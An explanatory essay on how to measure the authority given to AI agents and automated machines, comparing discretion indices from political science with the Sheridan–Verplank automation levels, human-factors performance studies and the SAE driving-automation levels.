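# Autonomy Levels and Discretion Indices as Measures of the Authority Given to AI Systems

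## What is being measured when people hand authority to an AI system?

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions on behalf of a user. It may search the web, edit files, run code or pay invoices. Whoever deploys the agent gives it authority by deciding which of these things it may do and which need someone's consent first. Two traditions offer ways to measure how much authority it has. Engineers sort machines into ordered levels of automation or autonomy, best known from self-driving cars. Political scientists read laws provision by provision and compute an index of the discretion that a legislature leaves to an executive agency. AI agents are machines that act under written permissions, so in principle either measure could fit them.

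Suppose an accounts department uses two AI agents. The first runs on a frontier model and can browse the web, write code and operate the payment system, but it must ask a clerk before every step. The second can only call a calculator, but it works through the day's figures overnight with nobody watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses similar examples to separate an agent's autonomy from its capacity to act. Which agent holds more authority depends on which property is being measured, and there are at least four candidates.

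### Capability, autonomy, tools and discretion

Capability is what a system can do, regardless of what its owner permits. The payment agent is far more capable. Much of what researchers publish about AI agents concerns capability, and the figure people quote most readily as a sign of independence comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the non-profit METR reports its tests. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of tasks, so it stays the same whether a model's owner lets it pay invoices or only read them. METR states explicitly on the page that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people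 can delegate every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, the calculator agent clearly has more autonomy. The word "designed" matters because a developer can keep the model, tools and environment fixed and still choose how often the agent stops to ask.

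The range of tools an agent can use is another separate matter. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "action space" as the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach, and "autonomy" as how independently the agent acts. An agent that often pauses for approval has low autonomy. The payment agent has a large action space and low autonomy, while the calculator agent has the reverse.

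Discretion is the room for choice that someone has within the limits on their authority. It is the hardest of the four to judge from the example. Nobody supervises the calculator agent, but it has almost nothing to decide, because a sum has one right answer. The payment agent chooses which invoice to query and which supplier to pay first, but none of these choices takes effect until the clerk agrees. It formally has very little discretion, but in practice it has a good deal if the clerk approves everything without reading it.

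Several recent works distinguish between these properties. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, gives two examples. A diagnostic agent with read-only access becomes more capable when it chooses its own queries, but it gains no power to change anything. A simple controller may carry out one pre-approved repair even though it has no general diagnostic ability. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot that is permitted to run a warehouse unaided is not automatically permitted to work as independently in a care home, even though the robot itself is the same.

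Capability and permission are not completely separate. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil, treats capability as a ceiling on the authority an organisation may sensibly grant, and leaves the organisation to decide how far below that ceiling to stay. This seems right, because permission to do something is useless to a system that cannot do it. Capability therefore affects how much authority is worth handing over, but it is not a measure of how much has been handed over.

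### Principals, delegates and constraints

The remaining terms come from political science. A principal is the person or body that hands over authority and on whose behalf it is used. Delegation is giving another party the authority to make a decision. In *Where does implementation lie*, a study of European Union law, the principals are legislators who give up a share of their responsibility, and the "agents" are the bodies that carry out the policy. Because "agent" already has a meaning in computing, "delegate" is a clearer word for the party that receives authority. The principal need not be the person using the system. In the accounts department, the firm is the principal, and the clerk who approves payments is one of its safeguards.

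*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes delegating authority from giving it away, and holds that delegation lasts only as long as some principal keeps the power to revoke or override. On this view, a car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is a delegate. The paper reserves "autonomous" for a system over which no principal retains any authority. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense, and can call the same car highly autonomous because the owner takes no part in the driving.

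For example, a firm might give its office manager 20,000 euros to furnish a new floor and let her choose the furniture, suppliers and layout. This is the authority delegated to her. The firm also sets constraints on how she may use it. She may not exceed the budget, her authority lapses at the end of June, and the finance director must approve any single order above 5,000 euros. She must also report her spending each month and consult the staff before she settles the floor plan. Each of these constraints has a counterpart in the list that Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) compiled for American statutes in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*. They define an executive agency's discretion as the authority delegated to it minus the constraints on its use. The manager's discretion can be defined in the same way.

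The rules in this example work in different ways. The budget removes options. The approval rule leaves options open but lets someone else veto them. The monthly report forbids nothing, though it may make her more careful. Anyone who measures authority by counting constraints has to decide whether to weight these equally.

A person can also receive a task with no discretion in it. If the firm had told the manager to order forty desks of a named model from a named shop on Monday, she would have had work to do but no decisions to make. Legislatures assign tasks both with and without discretion, and Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) contrast an example of each in *Delegating Powers*. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut tariffs by up to 50 percent on his own authority. Congress fixed the Social Security increase of 1973 at exactly 11 percent, so the officials who paid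 it out had plenty of work but almost no discretion.

Epstein and O'Halloran argue that a legislature loses the expertise and saved labour that made delegation attractive if it constrains an agency too tightly, and risks policies it never wanted if it constrains the agency too loosely. If they are right, principals choose how much discretion to give case by case, and it makes sense to look for a measure that can distinguish these choices.

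### Two instruments

An ordered level rates a whole system. An assessor picks the description that best fits the system from a short list arranged from least to most autonomous. Designers of such lists disagree about what to describe. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that some scales grade the tasks an agent performs, some grade the agent's role and others grade the role left to the user. Since a system may behave differently from task to task, the assessor also needs a rule for choosing a single grade. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* bases the grade on the strongest behaviour that a system performs without a new human decision. An agent that reads logs all day and may also restart one server would be graded on the restart.

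To produce a coded index, coders read the document that grants the authority and follow written rules to record whether particular features are present. A fixed formula then converts the record into a number. Epstein and O'Halloran's index runs from 0 to 1, rising with the share of a law's provisions that delegate authority and falling with the variety of constraints attached. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a statute is its configuration, meaning the tools, permissions, approval rules and limits it is deployed with. Coders record these features separately and never have to judge the agent as a whole.

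### What the numbers mean

Autonomy levels and discretion indices both produce numerals, which can carry more or less information. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. He classified scales by which changes to the numerals preserve the information they carry.

On a nominal scale, numbers are only names. A football player who wears 8 is not twice the player who wears 4, and the two could swap shirts without harm. An ordinal scale adds order. A harder mineral gets a higher number, but the gap in hardness between two neighbouring minerals may be large or small. An interval scale adds equal distances, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In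 Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Only a ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so that one value can be twice another.

The type of scale matters for averages, because an average of ordinal grades depends partly on labels that somebody chose for convenience. Suppose two tanneries grade their leather from 1 to 5. One produces three hides graded 1, 2 and 5, with a mean of about 2.7, and the other produces three hides graded 3, with a mean of 3. If they relabel the top grade as 8, the order of the grades stays the same, but the first tannery's mean rises to about 3.7, above the second's. The medians remain 2 and 3.

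Levels of autonomy appear to be ordinal. The discretion index may also be only ordinal, even though it has decimals and a zero that stands for no delegated authority, and Epstein and O'Halloran average it for each year. For Stevens, the type of scale depends on the operations used to assign the numbers, so decimals alone don't show that the index is more than ordinal. Whether the step from 0.2 to 0.3 represents as much added discretion as the step from 0.7 to 0.8 depends on whether the constraints in the formula deserve equal weight.

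Statisticians have never agreed on how strictly to apply this scheme. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, by Velleman and Wilkinson, describes almost fifty years of controversy. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data and often learned something from it. The scale types are probably best treated as a warning about which conclusions need further support.

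### Validity and agreement

A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) examines the validity of a score that records which kinds of constraint a law contains. One example is an early European regulation against discriminatory transport charges, which let the Commission postpone a deadline after consulting the Council and impose penalties after consulting the member states concerned. The paper compares it with a hypothetical version that lacks the second consultation requirement. The Commission would have more freedom under that version, but both laws get the same score because the score records only whether a law requires any consultation. A checklist for AI agents could have the same problem. If it had a single box for approval, it would not distinguish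 an agent that needs approval only to send emails from one that also needs approval to delete files.

Levels can also fail in a more basic way, by measuring the wrong property. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A scale based on these benchmarks may be precise and repeatable but still not measure what anyone has permitted an agent to do.

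Inter-rater agreement is how far independent coders give the same score to the same case. Raw percentages flatter the coders, since two people who guess will sometimes coincide, and researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 configurations, mark whether each agent needs approval before it spends money, and agree on 80. If each coder answers "yes" 70 times, they would agree on about 58 cases by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance (0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (1 − 0.58 = 0.42), which gives roughly 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Zheng and colleagues make consistency between reviewers a design principle for their levels, because a level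 may inform whether a system is approved for deployment and who is responsible for it. Only independent scoring of the same systems can show whether a scale meets this principle. Agreement also doesn't guarantee validity, since coders can agree perfectly on something unrelated to authority, such as the number of letters in an agent's name.

### Four tests for a measure of authority

The comparison between levels and an index depends on whether each measure puts cases in the right order, separates cases that differ, leads different coders to the same score, and produces scores that can be compared across years.

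A measure's ranking is easiest to check when two configurations differ only by one added permission or one deleted approval rule. The changed configuration grants at least as much authority as the original, so a measure that scores it lower is wrong. The two agents in the accounts department cannot be checked this way, because one has more tools and the other has fewer people watching it. Any ranking of them depends on how the measure weights reach against supervision. If two measures rank them differently, that alone does not show that either is wrong. The measures use different weights, which have to be justified separately.

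The more finely a measure distinguishes between systems, the harder it is for coders to agree on the scores. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels of permitted autonomy as a compromise between telling systems apart and keeping the scale usable. They expect most real applications to fall in the lowest three levels, so a large company's agents would mostly share three scores. An index can take many more values, but coders may disagree about each feature added to it, and some of the differences in the final scores may be noise.

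Autonomy levels and discretion indices are both unreliable for comparisons over time, but for different reasons. A level that refers to particular models or benchmarks goes out of date with them, which is why Zheng and colleagues want definitions based on observable behaviour and decision-making authority. An index can drift because the documents it scores change. Franchino and colleagues compared a score based on the kinds of constraint in a law with one based on how often the law uses them, relative to its length. The longer the law, the higher the first score was relative to the second. The correlation between length and this gap was 0.66 for constraints on national authorities and 0.59 for constraints on the Commission. A long law has more chances to mention each kind of constraint at least once, so part of any rise in the first score over time may come from longer laws. Configurations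 that get longer with each new version of an agent could inflate a constraint score in the same way.

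## What do the Sheridan–Verplank levels of automation order?

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a US Navy contract. The report reviews how people on the surface could control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed with a computer's help, and it lists ten ways to divide a decision between a human and a computer. Engineers have since applied the list to aircraft, oil drilling and buildings.

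### Supervising a machine on the seabed

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance. Teleoperators were attractive for undersea work in the 1970s because divers were reaching depths at which their work became very dangerous, and crewed submersibles needed costly pressure hulls and life support. But the machines were clumsy, and their operators had to deal with murky water and delayed signals. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs by itself. Engineers therefore proposed supervisory control, in which a person plans the work, gives orders, watches and steps in when necessary, while a computer controls the machine for short periods in between.

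Sheridan's laboratory was developing a system of this kind, and one of its programs took a nut off a bolt. The operator guided a mechanical hand to the nut and pressed buttons to record a series of commands. The hand gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the nut resisted with more than a set force, it was still on the bolt, so the hand returned to its starting position and turned it again. Once the nut came free, a second program put it in a box. The operator could stop the arm or take over at any moment. He delegated very little, since he had chosen the nut, the movements and the force, and the computer only checked whether the nut needed another turn.

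Sheridan recalled in his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the idea, held by many people at the time, that a system was either automated or not.

### The ten levels

Most readers know the levels from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded them. The table paraphrases both versions.

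| Level | Sheridan and Verplank (1978) | Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the human decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps with the options and suggests one, which the human may reject | The computer narrows the options to a few |
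| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts |
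| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides to | The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

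The versions differ from level 1 onwards. In the 1978 version, the computer carries out the human's decision even at level 1, which makes sense when the work is on the seabed and the person is on a ship. Designing Buildings, an online encyclopedia for the construction industry, keeps this wording. PetroWiki, the wiki of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, keeps the substance, with the human at level 1 doing the whole task except for the machine's actual operation. In the 2000 version, the human at level 1 acts without any help. A crane driver who decides every movement and pulls the levers is at level 1 in the 1978 version, but it is hard to say where she belongs in the 2000 version, because a machine does the lifting.

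A single recommendation appears at level 3 in the 1978 version but not until level 4 in the 2000 version. At level 6, the human has "plenty of time" to stop the computer in the 1978 version but only a restricted time in the 2000 version. A report that places a system at level 3 or level 6 is therefore ambiguous unless it names the version.

The steps also change different things. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes a growing part in finding options and choosing among them. At level 5, it can carry out its choice if the human approves. Level 6 replaces the approval with a veto, and level 7 removes the veto. Levels 8 and 9 change only what the human learns afterwards, while level 10, at least in the 1978 version, lets the computer decide whether to do the job at all.

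Even within the 1978 version, these changes don't all go in the same direction. The computer carries out the action at level 1, the human may carry it out at level 4, and the computer does so at level 5. Ranking the levels by execution alone would put level 1 above level 4. The 2000 wording avoids this by leaving execution to the human until level 5.

Ten levels also leave out many arrangements. The human or the computer can do each of three tasks: generate the options, choose between them and carry out the choice. The human can have a right of approval, a veto or neither, and the computer can report always, on request or only when it decides to. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. Some make no sense, because nobody can veto an action without hearing about it first. Others are ordinary, but the scale doesn't distinguish between them. For example, a computer that needs approval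 is at level 5 whether it always reports the outcome or never does.

### Does each step up transfer more authority?

To test the order one rule at a time, suppose an underwater vehicle often gets caught in old fishing line. Its computer can cut the line with a mechanical arm but may cut a cable by mistake.

At level 5, the computer asks the supervisor before it cuts, and does nothing if she has left the room. At level 6, it announces the cut and goes ahead unless she objects, even if she is away. This transfers authority to the computer, which can now act without anyone's agreement. How much authority it transfers depends on facts the level doesn't specify, such as how long she has to object and how many vehicles she is watching. With ten minutes and one vehicle, she controls the arm almost as fully as she did at level 5, but with two seconds and six vehicles, her veto gives her very little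 control.

At level 7, the supervisor has no veto and learns of the cut only after the arm has made it. For the same vehicle and arm, level 7 clearly gives the computer at least as much authority as level 6. The order is much less convincing when the systems differ. A computer that turns a camera without asking and then reports the new angle is at level 7, while one that cuts lines after a two-second warning is at level 6. The supervisor can turn the camera back, but she cannot mend a cut line from the ship. The scale still ranks the camera's computer as having more authority, which is a strange result, because it ignores what is at stake and whether anyone can undo the action.

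Levels 7 to 9 are the hardest part of the scale to interpret because the computer may take the same actions at all three. If authority means only the power to act, these levels should rank equally. But Epstein and O'Halloran count reporting requirements among the constraints on an agency, so by their definition a computer gains discretion when it no longer has to report.

Their definition seems better when decisions repeat. A supervisor who reads in a report that the computer cut a cable on Monday can change its instructions before Tuesday's dive. If she never finds out, the computer keeps a power that she would have taken away. For a single cut that nobody can reverse, the report makes much less difference, although the owner can still use it to decide whom to blame.

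The order of levels 8 and 9 depends on the supervisor's habits. At level 8, she can always find out what happened by asking, but she may not know there is anything to ask about. At level 9, the computer chooses what to report, and it may tell her about the cable without being asked. A supervisor who never asks would learn more at level 9. The computer's choice of what to report is still a reason to rank level 9 higher, but it adds only to the computer's authority over information and leaves its authority over the fishing line unchanged.

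The step to level 10 may be the largest in the 1978 version, because the computer, which has a job to do at every lower level, now decides whether the job should be done. It could leave the line alone and send the vehicle home. The 2000 wording, in which the computer decides everything and ignores the human, makes this change much harder to see.

The levels therefore rank authority reasonably well when a single rule changes, if reporting counts as a limit on authority. They are a poor guide to which of two quite different machines has more authority.

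### From one level to a profile

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens changed more than the wording in 2000. They divided a system's work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

- acquiring information, such as sensing and filtering data
- analysing information, such as combining the data into an assessment
- selecting a decision or action
- carrying out the action

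The ten levels cover only decision and action selection, one of the four functions in the 2000 model. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* lists the table under its 2000 title, "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". A complete description of a system in that model has an entry for each of the four functions.

For example, a hospital system might monitor the heart rate, blood pressure and test results of patients in intensive care and flag anything abnormal, so the acquisition of information is highly automated. It combines the symptoms into a likely diagnosis, so analysis is highly automated too. It then suggests one drug and dose and starts an infusion pump if the doctor approves, which puts the selection of the action at level 5. The pump delivers the drug without further help, so carrying out the action is also highly automated.

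Another hospital might do almost the reverse. Its doctors examine patients and diagnose them themselves. Once they enter the diagnosis, a computer selects the treatment, issues the prescription and tells the doctors afterwards. A nurse then gives the drug by hand. This system's profile is low, low, 7, low.

A single number would rank the second system above the first, because 7 is higher than 5. This is defensible as a ranking of authority over treatment, because the second computer decides which drug the nurse should give, while the first needs a doctor's agreement. But it is misleading as a ranking of automation in general, because the first computer does far more of the work. The profile keeps these two comparisons separate.

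Profiles also show how a system can influence a decision it has no authority to make. The doctor in the first hospital formally decides whether to accept or reject the suggested drug, but she relies largely on data the computer has selected and a diagnosis it has made. Her approval may depend on these early functions more than she realises.

The drawback of a profile is that it often doesn't produce a ranking. One system is clearly more automated than another if it is at least as high on all four functions and higher on at least one. The two hospital systems can't be ranked this way, because each is higher than the other on at least one function. As with the two agents in the accounts department, any ranking of them depends on the weights an assessor chooses.

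The separation isn't perfect either, because the ten levels for selecting an action also depend, from level 5 upwards, on who carries it out. The infusion pump therefore affects two scores in the first system's profile, the 5 and the final "high". To get four independent scores, an assessor would have to rewrite the levels to cover only the choice of action.

### Do levels predict how people perform?

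Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have mostly used levels of automation to predict performance. They want to know whether more automation makes work easier, and whether people can take over when the machine fails. Much of this research concerns situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening in the system they supervise.

Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested 30 people on a simulated control task. They varied whether the human, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out, and they made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. After a failure, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

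Two other results fit badly with a simple scale. Performance was significantly worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, although sharing the task falls between those two arrangements on the scale. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. The effects of automation evidently depended on which function the computer took over, as well as how much it did in total.

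A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ordered the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, counting a later function or a higher level as more automation. It would not have ranked profiles that cross, like those of the two hospitals, but none of the experiments compared such profiles. It then ranked the results in each condition, counting two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

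They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the outcome tends to rise with the degree of automation. These are the main averages:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
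| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 | 0.05 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.04 |

More automation thus tended to improve routine work and make failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The results for workload and awareness were mixed. With more automation, workload fell in six of the 12 experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose strongly in two. One of these two was Endsley and Kaber's experiment (tau = +0.80), even though their participants had a lower workload when the computer made the selection. Putting all the conditions in one order obscured this difference between functions.

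The meta-analysis also looked separately at six experiments in which automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, but the second figure is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments had a score for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people who stop choosing actions themselves find it harder to take over. This is plausible, and if it is right, the boundary between analysis and decision would be the most important one in the scheme.

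The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which designers could get most of the benefit with few drawbacks, though some had hoped a medium degree would allow this. Its general conclusion remains influential, and Johnson (2025), writing about factories designed around their workers, describes the trade-offs as clear.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, dispute that the conclusion applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and the results of those four were inconsistent. With more automation, routine performance fell among military personnel working outside their expertise (tau −0.82), rose among airline pilots (+1), and did not change among air traffic controllers or another military group. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of licensed nuclear operators in a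 full-scale simulator, more automation had no measurable effect on performance or workload, and it improved situation awareness, contrary to the general pattern.

This is a good reason not to apply the averages to a power plant, but it is weaker evidence that automation has no effect on experts. The method counts every non-significant difference as a tie, so a small experiment can easily produce a tau of zero even when the effect is real. Experiments with experts tend to be small because experts are hard to recruit.

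### The dispute over whether levels are useful

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its main complaint was that assigning a vehicle a single level misrepresents how it works, because it may do several things at once with different degrees of supervision. The board also thought that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together.

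Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich made a related objection in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018), arguing that designers should study how people and machines depend on each other instead of starting by deciding which does what. For the mechanical hand, a designer would ask whether the operator can see what the hand is doing, predict its next move and redirect it. The answers could be very different for two systems at the same level. An operator with a clear picture and a good stop button has much more control than one with a blurred picture, even if both have the same formal right to intervene.

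Jamieson and Skraaning's article was part of a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* about a paper by Kaber, who had co-written the 1999 experiment. They report that Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had produced conflicting results but still found levels handy and thought they were the best tool researchers could offer designers. He wanted more detailed models, and he cited the adoption of levels for driving automation as evidence that levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They also doubted that anyone would ever collect enough data on human performance to support more detailed models.

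Others defended the levels on different grounds. Endsley (2018) argued in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* that the division of work between human and machine remains a central design decision. If so, designers need some way to describe their choices, with or without a numbered list. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan answered the complaint that the levels give designers no guidance by pointing out that they were never intended to do so in the original report.

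Sheridan's answer is fair. If the levels were only meant to describe ways of sharing a decision, the experiments cannot refute them, because a description can be accurate without predicting anyone's workload. Nor can the experiments refute the levels as a measure of authority, since removing a supervisor's veto gives the computer more authority even if the supervisor performs as well as before.

But some practitioners have found that the levels don't work as descriptions either. Jamieson and Skraaning recount a 2014 workshop on automated drilling. A software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger had discussed the levels with his colleagues over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, and it doesn't show what was wrong with the levels.

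Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report on flight-deck automation, which found that several airlines had written policies with fixed levels of automation and later abandoned them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately or in different combinations, and these combinations didn't fall into a single order from least to most automated. For example, a pilot who lets the autopilot steer but controls the engines by hand hasn't clearly delegated more or less than one who steers by hand and leaves the engines to the automatic throttle. The airlines' revised policies let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation, without assigning it a level.

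## What do the SAE driving levels classify, and how has the law used them?

The car industry adopted fixed levels while several airlines gave them up. SAE International, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014 in document J3016. The levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where a system can drive wherever a person could. Most of the detail below comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A revised edition replaced it in September 2026.

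SAE's levels apply to individual features, so one car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 system for highways, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and a Level 4 system that parks the car after everyone has got out. The level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on. This avoids part of the Defense Science Board's complaint about levels of autonomy, because the whole vehicle doesn't need a single level.

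### The parts of driving

J3016 divides driving into parts and asks who is responsible for each. Most of them belong to the dynamic driving task, which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It has six subtasks:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out the response
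- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking
- making the car noticeable to others with lights, signals and the horn

The third and fourth subtasks together are called object and event detection and response. If a ball rolls into the street, they cover noticing the ball, recognising that a child may follow it, and braking.

SAE classes decisions about whether, when and where to travel as strategic. It excludes them from the dynamic driving task and assumes that the user makes them.

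The fallback is the response when a fault stops the system from driving properly, or when the car is about to leave the conditions the system was designed for. Whoever performs the fallback either takes over the driving or brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. In another, a system built for traffic jams reaches a crash scene it can't handle, and the person in the driver's seat takes over and steers around the crash.

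The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is meant to work. It can specify road types, speeds, weather, lighting, a geographical area and whether the road has lane markings.

### Deriving the six levels

Five questions about these parts determine a feature's level. The first is whether the feature controls steering or speed on a sustained basis. If it controls neither, it is at Level 0, even if it can brake in an emergency, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. The second is whether it controls both at once. If it controls only one, it is at Level 1.

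A feature that controls both steering and speed is at Level 2 if the driver must still watch for objects and events and supervise the feature. If the feature also handles objects and events, it performs the whole dynamic driving task and is at least at Level 3. It is at Level 3 if it ever relies on a person for the fallback. If it can always perform the fallback itself, it is at Level 4 when its operational design domain is limited and Level 5 when it is not.

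| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

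The 2026 edition changed the short descriptions of the levels. In 2021, Levels 2, 3 and 4 were called "partial", "conditional" and "high" driving automation. SAE International now describes Level 2 as driver support for steering and speed that needs continual supervision. Level 3 is automated driving under defined conditions in which a person must drive after an alert or an obvious malfunction, and Level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions in which nobody needs to drive to reduce the risk. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, which are in the body of the standard. The new wording is still an improvement because it describes what a person has to do, whereas "partial" and "high" sound like amounts of automation.

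### Do the numbers form a scale?

In the 2021 edition, SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". It denies that a higher number means a better feature, more sophisticated technology or a later stage of development. Taken literally, this would mean that the numbers only label the levels and do not rank them.

That seems too strong. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the system another part of the driving without removing any, and the step to Level 5 removes the limits on where it can drive. SAE itself refers to a "step-wise progression through the levels" when explaining how it adapted an earlier German scheme. It would be more accurate to say that the levels rank the system's role in driving, but not its quality or safety.

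Even if the levels are ordered, they don't measure amounts of authority. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both. The step from 2 to 3 relieves the person of watching the road, and the step from 4 to 5 gives the system no new task. There is no basis for treating these steps as equal, so a Level 4 feature doesn't have twice the authority of a Level 2 feature.

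SAE also rules out fractional levels. A Level 3 feature that can bring the car to a safe stop in most emergencies is not at Level 3.5, because someone must still be ready for the remaining emergencies. The industry often ignores this rule. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) uses "Level 2+" for advanced systems that can include hands-free driving, and mentions that some people write "L2++". These labels may reflect what a system can do, but the driver must still supervise it as at plain Level 2.

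### Who decides the level?

SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". It doesn't believe that any set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the feature, and the instructions it gives users help determine the users' role.

Poor performance therefore doesn't automatically change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it encounters one road it can't handle. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still has, by definition, the role of being ready to take over. A Level 4 feature stays at Level 4 when a company tests it with a safety driver who watches the road and intervenes, even though the driver supervises it as closely as they would a Level 2 feature.

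The manufacturer can't choose any label it likes, however. If a feature sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, SAE would classify it as Level 3. But an outsider may find the classification hard to check, because most of the evidence is the manufacturer's knowledge of its own design and testing.

Relying on design and instructions has some merit for a measure of authority, because a test drive mainly reveals capability. A Level 2 label correctly records that the car's owner kept the job of supervising, but not whether the owner is doing it. SAE International kept this approach in its new 2026 edition, where a driver who neglects the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver.

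### A campus shuttle and a car that steers almost anywhere

Suppose a university runs a driverless shuttle around a two-kilometre loop on its campus. The shuttle decides when to slow down for a cyclist and when to pull out from a stop, and it parks itself if a sensor fails. It is at Level 4 because it does all this without a human driver, but only on the loop.

A professor owns a car with a Level 2 feature that steers, accelerates and brakes on almost any road in the country. She has to watch the road the whole time and correct the feature when it misses something.

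If authority means the power to make a decision without anyone ready to overrule it, the shuttle has more than the car. The professor can overrule her car at any moment, and a Level 2 feature must disengage as soon as the driver asks. A Level 4 feature may delay handing control to a passenger who asks for it, for example until it has finished a tight bend, and some driverless vehicles have no controls for a passenger to use.

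If authority means the range of situations in which a system may act, the car has far more than the shuttle. The car can steer through a mountain pass at night or a crowded city junction, while the shuttle drives through the same few crossings every day. The shuttle's higher level ranks it above the car only if authority means independence and not range.

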